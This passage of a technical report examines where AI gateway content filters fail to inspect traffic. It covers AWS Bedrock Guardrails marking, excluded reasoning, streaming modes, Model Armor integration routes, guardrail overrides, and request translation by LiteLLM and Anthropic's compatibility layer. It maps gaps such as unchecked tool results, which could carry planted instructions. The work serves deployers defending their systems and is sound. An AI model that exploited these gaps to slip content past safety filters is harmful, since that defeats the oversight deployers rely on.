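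Some gateways let the deployer choose which parts of a conversation to filter. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a setting that sends Amazon's guardrail either the user's text alone or the full exchange, including system and assistant messages. Kong does not state whether the full exchange includes tool results.

### Selective marking in Amazon Converse

In Amazon's Converse API, as mentioned earlier, marking text with a `guardContent` block removes most unmarked text from inspection. Suppose the shop marks only the customer's newest message:

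| Part of the request | Text | Checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier customer message | "My machine is leaking." | No |
| Earlier model answer | "Which model do you have?" | No |
| New customer message, marked | "The one in the photo." | Yes |

If the shop had marked nothing, the guardrail would have checked all three messages. A mark in one message affects every other message in the conversation, so a deployer can easily lose coverage by accident. For example, Amazon's grounding check, which tests whether an answer agrees with a source document, requires the deployer to mark the source and the question. A shop that adds this check to reduce wrong answers also stops its harm filters from checking the unmarked messages.

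AWS's documentation conflicts with itself in two places. The first concerns system prompts. One table on the Converse page lists system prompts among the fields that the guardrail evaluates. Further down, AWS states that the guardrail does not assess a system prompt unless the deployer marks text in it, and a second table repeats this:

| | Some message text is marked | No message text is marked |
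|---|---|---|
| **System prompt has marked text** | Marked text in both | Marked text in the system prompt, and all messages |
| **System prompt has no marked text** | Marked text in the messages | All messages |

The second version is more specific and appears twice, so it is probably correct. The first table may only mean that the guardrail can evaluate system prompts. A deployer who wants to be sure can mark the system prompt. Marking it does not by itself reduce the coverage of messages.

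The second conflict concerns unmarked text in messages. In a highlighted warning, AWS says that the guardrail skips this text entirely. A few paragraphs later, it gives an example in which a word filter, which blocks exact words or phrases, still evaluates the text. AWS adds that the behavior depends on the type of filter but does not list which types evaluate unmarked text.

Because of this exception, the guardrail may block the shop's own instructions. This could happen if the shop uses a word filter to block a competitor's name, and its code adds the unmarked instruction "Never discuss" followed by that name to each customer message. The exception does not extend to tools, since AWS excludes tool results, definitions and arguments from word filters as well.

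Deployers cannot mark a tool result directly because a `guardContent` block holds only text or an image. They would have to copy the result's text into a marked block or check it in a separate call. They can turn on tracing to see how much of a request the guardrail checked, which was 39 of 72 characters in AWS's example.

Marking also lets the developer of one application weaken a guardrail that the whole company relies on. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* announced a remedy in April 2026. An administrator can enforce a guardrail on all model calls and choose whether it follows the developers' marks ("Selective") or ignores them ("Comprehensive"). AWS calls Comprehensive the safer default for administrators who do not want to depend on developers to mark the right text.

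According to AWS's *SelectiveContentGuarding*, administrators set the mode separately for messages and system prompts. There is no setting for tool fields, and AWS doesn't state there whether Comprehensive mode includes tool results.

An administrator who copies AWS's sample code may get the weaker mode. A preview version of AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) advised setting the option to `ignore` so that developers could not bypass the guardrail with marks, but the sample policy directly below sets it to `honor`.

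### Model reasoning

Amazon's guardrails do not check a model's reasoning. In May 2026, AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* described coverage of model responses as "excluding reasoning content blocks". Agentgateway's response filters check plain-text reasoning by default but exclude encrypted content. The other products in the comparison do not address reasoning.

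The exclusion matters most when an application shows the reasoning to users. A guardrail might mask a customer's phone number in the answer but leave it visible in the reasoning. If the application discards the reasoning, the gap matters less, although the reasoning may still influence which tools the model calls.

AWS gives no reason for the exclusion, but avoiding false alarms is a likely one. OpenAI warns that its moderation model can flag even a refusal if it discusses harmful content. A model's reasoning about whether to refuse a request for weapon instructions will probably mention weapons, and a filter that blocked such text would do so even when the model handled the request correctly.

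### Reasons to check less

Checking every field of every request is expensive for agents, because the application resends a growing conversation. Suppose an agent has a system prompt of 4,000 characters and makes 50 tool calls, one at a time, each of which returns 2,000 characters. The application sends 51 requests. Ignoring the other fields, the number of characters to check is:

```
Everything in each request:  51 × 4,000 + 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 50) = 2,754,000
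Each piece of text once:     4,000 + 50 × 2,000                      =   104,000
```

Checking everything each time processes about 26 times as much text. AWS charges for guardrails by the amount of text and the number of safeguards, so the bill would grow in proportion. This is a good reason to check only new content, as Portkey does, but it doesn't justify skipping tool results, since checking each result once accounts for most of the lower total.

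Each check also takes time, which Microsoft estimates at 50 to 100 milliseconds per checkpoint. An agent that makes 50 tool calls in sequence, with a check before and after each, would spend 5 to 10 seconds on 100 checks. Agentgateway gives 50 to 200 milliseconds for an outside moderation service but less than 1 millisecond for simple pattern matching, which can find things like credit card numbers. By default, Portkey avoids the delay by running its checks in parallel with the model call, but in this mode it only logs the results and cannot block anything.

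The third reason is false alarms on text the deployer trusts. A system prompt that tells a model how to respond to threats or self-harm has to mention them, and a filter may flag those words. AWS notes that deployers may want to evaluate only the user's input and leave out system instructions, search results and conversation history. Avoiding false alarms is a reasonable justification for leaving out system instructions, which the deployer writes, but a much weaker one for leaving out search results, which may come from outsiders.

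Some tool results do deserve trust, though. In *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, a Microsoft forum post, JDA (2026) reported that a violence filter was blocking a forensic engineering firm's agent. The agent searched the firm's own case files, and the filter reacted to factual descriptions of workplace accidents, such as those involving forklifts. This is one user's account, but any firm whose records describe injuries could have the same problem.

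Whether a field is safe to skip therefore depends on who wrote its contents. Microsoft advises deployers who get false alarms to consider exempting trusted sources from the scan for document attacks, and also suggests logging detections without blocking. AWS's Strands sample lets a developer assign a different guardrail to each tool, such as strict content filtering for web search and a personal-data check for customer records. For the same reason, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced a way to choose checks separately for each step of an agent's work.

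## Why does the same filter cover less on some routes than on others?

A filter checks only the content that other software sends to it. If a deployer's own code calls the filter, the deployer decides what to send. If a vendor has built the filter into a gateway or a model platform, that product determines what is sent, and it may leave out content that the filter could check. Two deployers can therefore use the same classifier with the same settings and get different coverage.

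### Seven routes to Model Armor

An application can call Google's Model Armor directly or reach it through six integrations with other Google Cloud products. Google Cloud documents large differences between these routes:

| Route | Content scanned | Traffic covered | Can block by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API call | Text, documents, images | Whatever the application sends | No |
| Agent Gateway | Text | All models and clouds | Yes |
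| Apigee | Text | All models and clouds | Yes |
| Gemini Enterprise | Text, documents (but not the images inside them) | All models and clouds | Yes |
| Google's MCP servers | Text | Google's own MCP servers | Yes |
| Service Extensions | Text | Models that use OpenAI's format, agents and MCP servers, on all clouds | Yes |
| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Text | Gemini models, non-streaming only | Yes |

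Agent Gateway controls traffic to and from AI agents, Apigee is a general API gateway, and Service Extensions adds checks to a load balancer, which distributes network traffic among servers. The two products whose names begin with "Gemini" are easy to confuse. Gemini Enterprise, a ready-made assistant for companies, scans documents, but the Agent Platform, which is for developers who build on Gemini models, does not.

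Suppose the shop builds its support chat on the Agent Platform and turns the integration on. When a customer sends a question with a photo and a PDF receipt, Model Armor does not scan the photo or the receipt. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the integration does not support sanitizing prompts "that contain documents or file uploads", which could mean that Model Armor skips only the attachments or that it skips the whole message, including the question. The shop can find out by attaching a harmless PDF to a sentence that its settings should block.

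The integration covers only the `generateContent` API method, and only when the answer arrives all at once. If 70 percent of the shop's requests stream their answers, it covers at most 30 percent of requests, even though the setting applies to the whole project. The documentation does not list Google's newer Interactions API as covered, so a deployer who moves to it should test the filter again.

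Agent Gateway has nearly the opposite restriction. On traffic between a client and an agent, Model Armor checks only the streaming method `streamQuery`, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway*. The agent must also be built with Google's Agent Development Kit and run on Google's Agent Runtime. The gateway does not send other payloads to Model Armor, including those of agents built with LangChain, a widely used open-source toolkit. On traffic between an agent and outside systems, Model Armor covers MCP servers, services that use OpenAI's format, and messages between agents in a protocol called A2A. A good deal of traffic can therefore go unchecked even though the table's entry is "all models and clouds".

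For models that a deployer runs on Google's Kubernetes service, Google Cloud's *Configure an extension to call a Google service* lists five OpenAI API endpoints that Service Extensions supports: Assistants, Chat Completions, the older Completions, Messages and Threads. The list does not include the Responses API, which the shop used for its warranty question.

Timing explains some of these differences, because at least five of the six integrations are older than image screening. But it does not explain the lack of document screening, since the integrations with the Agent Platform, MCP servers and Agent Gateway scan only text even though, according to Google Cloud's release notes, they all came after Model Armor began screening Office files. Each integration needs its own code to find attachments in a request, and checking files adds delay, so Google may have left documents out to keep the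 integrations simple and fast.

### What the integrations add

The direct route covers the most kinds of content, but it only reports what it finds, so the shop's code has to do the blocking. All six integrations can block content, and some also check content that the shop's code would never handle. In Gemini Enterprise, Agent Runtime and Apigee, Model Armor checks intermediate steps, such as the web search results a model bases its answer on. Google Cloud logs a block at this stage as `SANITIZE_USER_PROMPT`, so a developer reading the log could blame the customer for text that came from a website.

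The route can also change what happens after a detection. Agent Gateway can redact content. On the Agent Platform, Model Armor detects personal data but does not return a masked version, so in blocking mode it stops the whole message. A shop that wanted to mask phone numbers would instead block every customer message that contained one.

Google tells deployers to call the API directly for documents, and they can still use the integration alongside it. The extra calls count toward a default quota of 1,200 a minute. In Google's example, 500 users a minute need 1,000 calls, one for each prompt and one for each response. A photo needs a separate call, so if all 500 users attached one, the deployer would need 1,500 calls a minute, which exceeds the default quota.

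### Endpoints and models that gateways skip

Portkey decides by endpoint whether to run any guardrail at all. In documentation from October 2026, Portkey lists whole families of endpoints that run none:

- audio
- images
- files
- batch jobs
- fine-tuning, which trains a model further on the deployer's own examples
- the Assistants API, including its conversation threads

Portkey runs guardrails only where it can extract text from the input or output, but several of the endpoint families it excludes carry text. An image generation request contains a written prompt, and a transcription endpoint returns a transcript.

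Batch processing is the most surprising exclusion, because a batch can contain the same requests as a chat. Suppose the shop has 5,000 customer emails to answer overnight. Portkey can check each email and answer if the shop's application sends the emails one at a time to the chat endpoint. But if the application uploads the same emails as a file and starts a batch job with the same model, Portkey doesn't run guardrails at either step.

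A smaller gap may affect long-running answers. On the Responses endpoint, Portkey applies guardrails when an application submits a request but not when it retrieves a stored response. If the first call returns before the model finishes, the output guardrail may have nothing to check, and the application then retrieves the finished answer without a guardrail check.

Which parts of an exchange Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, filters depends on the type of model. According to Cloudflare's *Supported model types*, its gateway checks both prompts and responses for models that generate text, but only prompts for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. This is reasonable, since a harm classifier couldn't interpret those numbers. But the gateway also checks only the prompt when it cannot identify the model type, even though the response may be ordinary text that a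 customer will read. New and custom models seem most likely to go unidentified, so a company that switches to one could lose its output filter without changing the filter's settings.

A filter can also run on an image generator's response without checking the image. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, in a preview build of the company's documentation, the gateway evaluates the text of the response, including any web address that points to a generated image, but does not fetch the image.

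### One classifier behind two gateways

Some gateways use Model Armor itself as their filter, which allows a comparison of routes with the same classifier. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* describes a plugin that inspects only chat prompts and chat responses, and by default sends Model Armor only the last message. Agentgateway by default sends Model Armor the same fields it sends Amazon's guardrail, including tool results. If an attacker planted instructions in a web page that the shop's agent reads, Model Armor would receive them through agentgateway but probably not through Kong, which usually extracts the user's last message.

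Kong recommends its default of sending less because combining several messages in one check reduces accuracy. In the earlier formula *c* × *r*, Kong accepts a lower *c* (inspection) in return for a higher *r* (recognition). Whether this trade-off helps depends on how much harm arrives outside the last message, which could be most of it for an agent that browses the web.

Kong also advises deployers to turn off Model Armor's floor settings, Google's baseline protection for all `generateContent` calls in a project. The floor settings conflict with the plugin and, according to Kong, fail in some modes, such as streaming. But they cover the whole project, while the plugin covers only traffic that passes through Kong. If the shop has a second application that calls Gemini directly from the same project, turning off the floor settings would remove that application's baseline protection.

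Faults in a gateway can reduce coverage further. Before version 3.14, Kong's plugin silently ignored results from any Model Armor filter type it did not recognize, even when the filter had detected a problem. Newer versions block the request. On 15 September 2026, Kong released a fix for guardrail plugins that failed to extract the prompt from OpenAI requests with the content type `input_text`, which holds the customer's question in the shop's request.

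### Streaming

Most chat applications stream their answers, showing the text as the model generates it so the customer can start reading right away. This is a problem for output filters, because a classifier may need the end of an answer to judge the beginning.

A model that produces 50 tokens a second takes eight seconds to finish a 400-token answer, and a filter that requires the complete text cannot start before then. The gateway can hold the answer back until the check is done, but the customer then sees an empty screen for eight seconds plus the time of the check. Or it can send each piece immediately, in which case the customer has most of the answer before the check begins.

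Portkey sends each piece of a streamed response immediately. When the stream ends, it runs the output guardrails on the assembled text and can send the results as one more piece. It calls these results "informational only" because they cannot trigger a retry or a switch to another model. They are off by default, and Anthropic's SDK cannot read them even when a developer turns them on. Input guardrails still work as usual, so if one denies a request, Portkey blocks it before the model's first token.

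Amazon checks the answer in parts instead. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes:

- **Synchronous (the default):** The guardrail holds back one or more pieces, checks them and then releases them. The customer sees the text with a short delay.
- **Asynchronous:** The guardrail releases each piece at once and checks it in the background. When it finds a violation, it blocks the pieces that follow.

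In asynchronous mode, the customer can see harmful text before the check finishes. If a check takes half a second, a model that writes 50 tokens a second will have sent about 25 more by the time the result arrives. Some content can do harm in just a few words. A phone number, for example, appears on the screen as soon as the piece containing it arrives, and AWS does not support masking of personal data in this mode. The guardrail's policies are the same in both modes. The mode is set by a field in the request, `streamProcessingMode`, so an administrator who reviews only the guardrail will not see which mode is in use.

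Even in synchronous mode, checking in parts can miss a threat split across two parts. Larger parts reduce this risk but lengthen the delay.

The products differ widely in what they do with a streamed answer:

| Product | Handling of a streamed answer | Can it keep harmful text from the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, synchronous | Checks each part before release | Yes |
| Amazon, asynchronous | Releases each part, checks it in the background | Only the later parts |
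| Microsoft Foundry | Releases segments until it detects filtered content | Yes, from that point on |
| Kong with Model Armor | Checks buffered parts, ends the stream on a violation | Mostly; some may appear briefly |
| Bifrost with Model Armor | Collects the complete answer, then checks it | Yes |
| Cloudflare, gateway endpoints | Holds the complete answer, returns it in one piece | Yes |
| Cloudflare, REST API | Sends everything, logs the result | No |
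| Portkey | Sends everything, then checks | No |
| Model Armor in the Agent Platform | Outside the documented coverage | No |

The two Cloudflare rows concern the same guardrail, used through different endpoints. On the gateway endpoints, the guardrail still protects the customer, but streaming is unavailable. The REST API allows streaming, but the client receives the full answer whatever the check finds. In August 2026, Cloudflare said streaming support was planned for a future update.

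Google has started to close the gap on the direct route. Since May 2026, a preview feature has let applications stream text to Model Armor. A developer on the Agent Platform could use it to check streamed Gemini answers, but would have to write the code that holds back or cuts off the text.

### When one guardrail replaces another

A deployer can configure filters at several levels, such as for a project, a model or a single request. Filters set at one level often replace those set at another instead of adding to them.

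On the Agent Platform, Model Armor can either replace Gemini's built-in safety filters or run alongside them. If a developer attaches a template, which is a saved set of filter settings, to a request, the template overrides the project's floor settings for that call, and the platform ignores the built-in filters. A request that both attaches a template and configures built-in filters fails with an error. Floor settings, by contrast, run together with any built-in filters the developer configures, and the stricter result applies. Adding a template could therefore reduce coverage, because Gemini's built-in filters have categories for images, while this integration of Model Armor checks only text.

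Microsoft lets developers use a header to choose a guardrail for a single request, overriding the one on the model. The header does not work for chats with image input, where Microsoft applies the default guardrail. If the shop names its own custom guardrail in every request, a customer who attaches a photo of a washing machine gets different settings from one who only types.

With agents, the replacement is complete. Microsoft (2025) introduced guardrails for agents at its Ignite conference, and an agent without one inherits the guardrail of its model. An agent with its own guardrail uses only that. Microsoft illustrates the rule with a model whose guardrail sets violence detection to High for user input and output. An agent that uses this model has a guardrail with violence detection set to Low at the same two points and no violence control for tools. The outcome at each stage is:

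| Stage | Model's guardrail | Agent's guardrail | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user sends a message | High | Low | Scan at Low |
| The agent calls a tool | Cannot check tools | No control | No scan |
| The tool responds | Cannot check tools | No control | No scan |
| The agent answers the user | High | Low | Scan at Low |

The agent still runs on the model, but the model's High setting has no effect at any stage. The two tool stages are unchecked because nobody added a violence control for them to the agent's guardrail. They would have been unchecked even without the override, since a model's guardrail cannot check tool stages.

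It is less clear whether the user has lost protection. Microsoft labels High "most restrictive" and Low "least restrictive", which would make the agent's guardrail the weaker one. But the definitions next to these labels imply the opposite, because High flags only the most severe content, while Low flags everything of low severity and above. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, written for the older Foundry portal, supports the definitions by describing filtering of low, medium and high severity as the strictest configuration. If the definitions are right, the agent's guardrail would flag a mildly violent sentence that the model's guardrail would let through.

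The mistake is probably in the labels, which could mislead deployers. Microsoft advises deployers to start with restrictive settings by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and to relax them later. Under the definitions, a deployer who follows this advice starts with the weakest filter. Testing the filter with a low-severity sentence would show which reading is right.

The default is different for hosted agents, which developers package as containers for Microsoft to run. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* describes an optional setting, `rai_config`, in the agent's definition. If the developer leaves it out, the agent runs without a content safety guardrail and does not inherit one. If the developer includes it without naming a policy, Microsoft applies its default guardrail. The model's guardrail may still check the agent's calls to a Foundry model, but a deployer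 would need to test this before relying on it.

### What "switched on" means

A deployer who turns on a filter can infer that some requests reach it, most likely plain text sent through a common endpoint, but the filter may not block any of them. The command that connects Model Armor's floor settings to the Agent Platform selects a mode that only inspects. The filter blocks nothing until the deployer runs a second command, and the deployer can't see its findings without enabling Cloud Logging.

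A successful test proves more, but only for the route the deployer tested. Google suggests sending a prompt that violates the settings and checking the response for the block reason `MODEL_ARMOR`. If it appears, Model Armor is blocking text prompts in non-streaming `generateContent` calls, under whichever policy applied to that request. The same words could still get through in a PDF or a photo, and the test doesn't cover streamed answers.

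Deployers should therefore ask a vendor or colleague for a statement about the filter that names the route, the content, the policy and the action. An adequate answer for the shop might be: "Model Armor blocks text prompts and responses in non-streaming `generateContent` calls, under the project's floor settings." The shop can tell from that sentence that it needs another check for receipts, photos and streamed answers.

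## What is lost when a request is translated between providers' formats?

A gateway often rewrites a request before sending it to the model. A filter that runs before the rewrite checks a different version of the request from a filter that runs after it, and only the later version is certain to match what the model receives.

Suppose the shop wrote its support chat for OpenAI's Chat Completions API and now wants to try Claude. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that accepts requests in OpenAI's format and converts them for Claude. The shop changes the web address, key and model name and keeps most of its code. Gateways offer more combinations. LiteLLM, for example, accepts requests in the format of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Bedrock and calls any provider that supports them.

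Translation is common because the providers never agreed on one format. *LLM-Rosetta* (Ding, 2026) compares four major ones: OpenAI's Chat Completions and Responses, Anthropic's Messages, and Google's Generative AI format. Translating directly between every pair of *n* formats takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 two-way converters, or 6 for four formats and 45 for ten. LLM-Rosetta instead converts each format to and from a neutral one, so four formats need only four converters. Argonne National Laboratory uses it in a gateway that gives researchers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a single address.

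### Four outcomes

A translator can do four things to a piece of content:

| Outcome | Example | Possible effect on filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | A customer's question keeps its wording and its role | None |
| Moved | A system message goes from the middle of a chat to the front | The filter may look in the old place |
| Relabelled | Model reasoning becomes ordinary text | The filter may apply the wrong rule |
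| Dropped | An earlier refusal disappears | The filter may check something the model never receives |

Translation can create a gap in input filtering when it moves or relabels content, because the content still reaches the model but in a place or under a label that the filter may not expect. Dropped content does not create this gap, since the model never receives it.

### Anthropic's compatibility layer

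OpenAI lets developers put system messages anywhere in a conversation. Anthropic's layer collects them, joins them with line breaks and places them ahead of all other messages. Suppose the shop's code looks up an order during a chat and adds the courier's note as a system message:

```
As the shop sends it:
  system:     Answer only questions about our washing machines.
  user:       My machine never arrived.
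  assistant:  What is your order number?
  user:       4471
  system:     Courier's note: left with neighbour on 2 May.
```

As Claude receives it:
  system:     Answer only questions about our washing machines.
              Courier's note: left with neighbour on 2 May.
  user:       My machine never arrived.
  assistant:  What is your order number?
  user:       4471
```

The translation keeps every word but puts the courier's note in the same field as the shop's own instructions. A filter that skips the system prompt, assuming the deployer wrote it, would also skip the note. A filter that checks only the last message, as Portkey's do, would check the note if it ran before the translation, but the order number if it ran afterwards. Claude also can't tell that the note arrived late in the chat. Anthropic's native API avoids this by accepting system messages partway through a conversation.

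As of November 2026, the layer ignores 14 of the 26 general request fields that Anthropic lists. Most of the 14 are settings, such as `seed`, and carry no content for a filter to check. But if an OpenAI model declined a request earlier in the conversation and the application stored this as a refusal block, the layer leaves the block out, so Claude receives the customer's request without the refusal that followed it.

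Information is also lost when the response is translated back. OpenAI's format has a `refusal` field in the model's answer, but Anthropic's layer always leaves it empty. A developer who counts refusals by reading this field would count none after switching to Claude, however often Claude declined. The layer also doesn't return Claude's thinking, although the native API can return a summary of it.

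Translation can also drop the request for a safety check. The field that requests OpenAI's inline moderation scores is not on Anthropic's list of supported fields. Since the layer silently ignores most unsupported fields, the shop would probably get a normal answer with no scores. If the shop's code treats missing scores as a pass, it would let everything through.

Some unsupported content is dropped silently, but audio and file parts cause an error, so a customer's PDF receipt would stop the request. Anthropic presents the layer as a way to test its models and points developers to the native API for several of the missing features. The losses matter more if a shop keeps using the layer after a successful trial.

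### LiteLLM's mapping

LiteLLM's *v1/messages → /responses Parameter Mapping* sets out a translation in the opposite direction, as of November 2026. An application written for Claude sends a request in Anthropic's format, and LiteLLM converts it for OpenAI's Responses API. The user's text and images keep their content and their role. Other parts change:

| In Anthropic's format | In OpenAI's format | Outcome |
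|---|---|---|
| Tool result inside a user message | Separate item outside any message | Moved |
| Tool call inside an assistant message | Separate item outside any message | Moved |
| Reasoning block in an assistant message | Ordinary assistant text | Relabelled |
| Any tool named `web_search` | OpenAI's own web search tool | Relabelled |
| Non-text block in the system prompt | Nothing | Dropped |
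| `top_k`, a setting for word choice | Nothing | Dropped |

The first change takes the shop's warranty record away from any filter that checks only user messages.

Relabelling old reasoning as text can increase a filter's coverage. Amazon's guardrails, for example, check text but skip reasoning blocks, so a filter with the same rule would start checking old reasoning once LiteLLM had relabelled it. It might also raise more false alarms. LiteLLM does the reverse with responses, turning OpenAI's reasoning summaries into Anthropic-style thinking blocks. An output filter that skips thinking blocks would check these summaries before the conversion but not after it.

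The web search rule checks only a tool's name or type. If the shop had a function called `web_search` that searched its own manuals, the published rule would give the OpenAI model a search of the open web instead. As with Anthropic's server tools, the results would bypass the shop's own filters.

An unrelated setting can change the format a request is translated into. If the application specifies `stop_sequences` (strings that make the model stop writing), LiteLLM uses Chat Completions instead of Responses, and the two formats store tool results differently. A developer who adds a stop sequence to shorten answers therefore also changes where a filter placed after the translation must check for the warranty record.

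The mapping has no entry for a document in a user message, even though Anthropic's format allows one. A PDF receipt might get through, be dropped or cause an error, and the shop would have to test which. Some statuses are also lost when the response is translated back. When OpenAI marks an answer as incomplete, LiteLLM normally gives the reason as `max_tokens`, which means the answer reached its length limit. If a content filter had cut the answer short, the application would get the wrong explanation.

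By default, LiteLLM returns an error when a request includes a parameter that the model does not support, according to an April 2026 copy of its *Drop Unsupported Params* documentation. Developers can set `drop_params` to remove such parameters instead. This lets the same code run with many providers, but developers no longer get an error when a parameter is unsupported.

### The images that vanished

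In March 2026, LLM-Rosetta's developers tested how their translator worked in practice. They ran live sessions with three command-line tools for programmers: OpenCode, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. A gateway connected the tools to a model behind OpenAI's Chat Completions API. It translated requests from Gemini CLI and Claude Code, but passed OpenCode's along because they already used OpenAI's format. The developers looked for rejected requests, missing data and wrong behavior, and fixed the converter as they found faults.

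One of these faults was the image-dropping bug mentioned earlier. Gemini CLI puts an image in a field called `inlineData`, the spelling in Google's web API. The converter looked for `inline_data`, the spelling in Google's Python library, so it did not recognise the image, logged a warning and produced an empty text message. The developers fixed this by accepting both spellings, and list 23 field names that needed the same fix.

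This was data loss, not a safety failure, because the model never received the images. But a filter can easily have the same fault. A filter that looked for images only under `inline_data` would find none in Gemini CLI's request. If the translator accepted both spellings, the model would still receive the image, and the filter's log would look the same as for a message without one. Any program that recognises content by field name has this weakness, because it has to know every name the content can have.

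The same images exposed a second fault that, unlike the first, was hard to overlook. After the converter extracted an image, the code for the target formats stopped with an error because it required the data in a different layout.

Message roles also caused errors. OpenAI and Anthropic reject a request if a tool call has no matching result, so LLM-Rosetta has a repair step that looks for unanswered calls. This step searched for results under the role "tool" and missed those that still had the role "user", which Google and Anthropic use. In a related fault, Gemini CLI gave a tool result a different ID from the one the converter had given the call, so the repair step treated the call as unanswered and inserted a placeholder result.

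In the shop's warranty lookup, a filter that ran before this step would have approved the real record, and the model could then have received a placeholder instead. The placeholder was harmless, but the filter could not have checked it because it was added later.

Ding's evaluation, published in April 2026, helps explain why live sessions were worth the effort. LLM-Rosetta passes 1,364 tests, but only ten of them translate from one provider's format to another's. Many of the others check a single converter, including round trips that translate a request into the neutral format and back. Ding calls the round trip the easier case and acknowledges that tests written alongside a converter may rely on the same assumptions. For example, a converter that handles only the spelling `inline_data` can pass every round trip in which the test data uses that spelling.

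LLM-Rosetta reports that Google's API is the least strict, since it accepts requests with missing tool results and mismatched IDs. A translator tested only against Google's API could therefore have faults that appear when it sends requests to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Two programs, one request

In a gateway that both filters and translates, one program extracts content for the filter and another converts the request for the model, and the two can parse the same request differently. LiteLLM has separate extraction code for each endpoint, and its *Adding Guardrail Support to Endpoints* includes a sample for developers who add new ones. When a message contains a list of blocks, the sample collects the contents of each block's `text` field.

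Now suppose the shop's application sends this message, in simplified Anthropic format, with a warranty record and a follow-up question:

```
{ "role": "user",
  "content": [
    { "type": "tool_result",
      "tool_use_id": "call_1",
      "content": "Covered until 14 March 2027" },
    { "type": "text",
      "text": "Does that include the pump?" } ] }
```

The sample code would send the filter only the question, because the warranty record is under `content`. LiteLLM's mapping for the model, which has a rule for tool results, would deliver both:

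```
[ { "type": "function_call_output",
    "call_id": "call_1",
    "output": "Covered until 14 March 2027" },
  { "type": "message",
    "role": "user",
    "content": [
      { "type": "input_text",
        "text": "Does that include the pump?" } ] } ]
```

Neither program has malfunctioned. The sample is also only a template, and LiteLLM's finished code for Anthropic's format may extract more. What a filter covers here depends on both its rule and its position:

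| Filter's rule | Checked before translation | Checked after translation |
|---|---|---|
| `text` fields in messages | Question | Question |
| Everything in user messages | Question and warranty record | Question |
| `text` fields and `function_call_output` items | Question | Question and warranty record |

Moving a filter from one side of the translator to the other can therefore add or lose the warranty record, even if the filter's rule stays the same.

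A filter placed before translation checks what the application sent, with the original roles. It can distinguish the courier's note from the opening instructions and treat reasoning differently from an answer. But it has to support every format clients use, and it cannot check anything the translator adds.

A filter placed after translation checks what the model will receive, including any translation errors. It is therefore better for preventing coverage gaps, provided that its rule fits the new format. However, it has less information about who wrote each part of the request, and a gateway that serves several providers needs a rule for each provider's format.

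Running the filter in both positions would combine the advantages but require a second check. Translation adds almost no delay. Ding measured median times below 0.08 milliseconds for converting a request into the neutral format and back, a tiny fraction of the time a typical filter check takes.

LiteLLM also offers filter vendors a common interface, described in LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* as of December 2026. The gateway extracts text, images and tool data from a request. On its three main chat endpoints, it also gives the filter the conversation in OpenAI's chat format, even if the client used Anthropic's, so the vendor supports one format instead of three.

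The filter's copy of a request may lack fields and blocks that OpenAI's chat format does not define. If an application sends a request in Anthropic's format to Claude, the model may receive a block that is missing from the filter's copy, which is the reverse of what happened to the images in LLM-Rosetta. Vendors who want the client's own version can have the deployer turn on `forward_messages_as_sent`, but then they have to handle several formats again.

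If a filter replaces a phone number with a placeholder, LiteLLM has to translate the result back, putting the edited text where the original was. On the Responses endpoint, if a filter returns one text per message, its output may not match the pieces LiteLLM extracted. When they don't match, LiteLLM rejects the request, because sending it on would expose the unmasked number.

### What the standards cover

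A shared standard could specify how messages are structured, how a filter reports its verdict, or how a system records what the filter checked. Work on message structure is well advanced. The other two are mostly missing:

| Effort | Message structure | Safety verdicts | Record of what a filter checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's formats, as a de facto standard | Yes | No shared format | No |
| Open Responses | Yes | No | No |
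| Model Context Protocol | For tools | Draft proposal | No |
| OpenTelemetry | For logs of model calls | General scores and labels | No, but it can record the model's input |

**OpenAI's formats.** Ding describes Chat Completions as an early de facto standard, and most newer providers, including Mistral and DeepSeek, have adopted one of the four major formats. *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2026), a March draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, takes OpenAI's Responses API as its reference and adds optional features such as automatic failover between providers.

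A filter vendor can't tell from the label "OpenAI-compatible" where a provider puts tool results, because OpenAI has two formats that put them in different places. Even when a provider matches the format, its safety signals may not work. For example, Anthropic leaves the `refusal` field empty.

OpenAI has released Open Responses, an open specification based on its Responses API, with support from Hugging Face, Vercel and others, according to InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* (2026). Open Responses' *Specification* defines common structures for messages, tool calls, reasoning and streaming, but describes no field for a filter's result. Its five error types cover problems such as a malformed request or too much traffic, but none is for blocked content. It defines an incomplete item as one for which the model ran out of tokens. A provider whose filter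 stops an answer halfway therefore has to report this through a more general error or its own extension.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises what tools send back. The 28 July version of *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lets tools return text, images, audio, links to resources and embedded resources, and has a separate field for structured data. It requires servers to sanitise their outputs but does not define how a server or filter should report the result.

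Structured data could escape a text filter. The protocol recommends, but does not require, that a tool repeat such data in a text block, mainly so that older software can use it. In one of the protocol's own examples, a tool that lists users returns their names and email addresses as text but includes their ID numbers only in the structured version. A filter that checked only the text block would miss the ID numbers.

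The Model Context Protocol (MCP) may get a standard for verdicts on content. Its *Interceptors Charter*, from April 2026, set up a working group led by engineers from Bloomberg, Saxo Bank and Nordstrom. The charter describes existing proxies and gateways as largely unable to work together. The group plans to define "validators", which inspect content and return a pass or fail decision, and "mutators", which change it. The plan covers model calls as well as tools, so a company could in principle use the same validator at every checkpoint of an agent. In a July copy, the central proposal was still a draft with no target date.

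**OpenTelemetry** is an open standard for recording what software does, and it has conventions for AI models. It defines a field for the messages a model received, which are divided into roles and typed parts. It also defines fields for an evaluation's name, score and label. The label can be "pass" or "fail", so a deployer could store a filter's verdict there, although the standard's examples of evaluations concern quality, such as the relevance of an answer.

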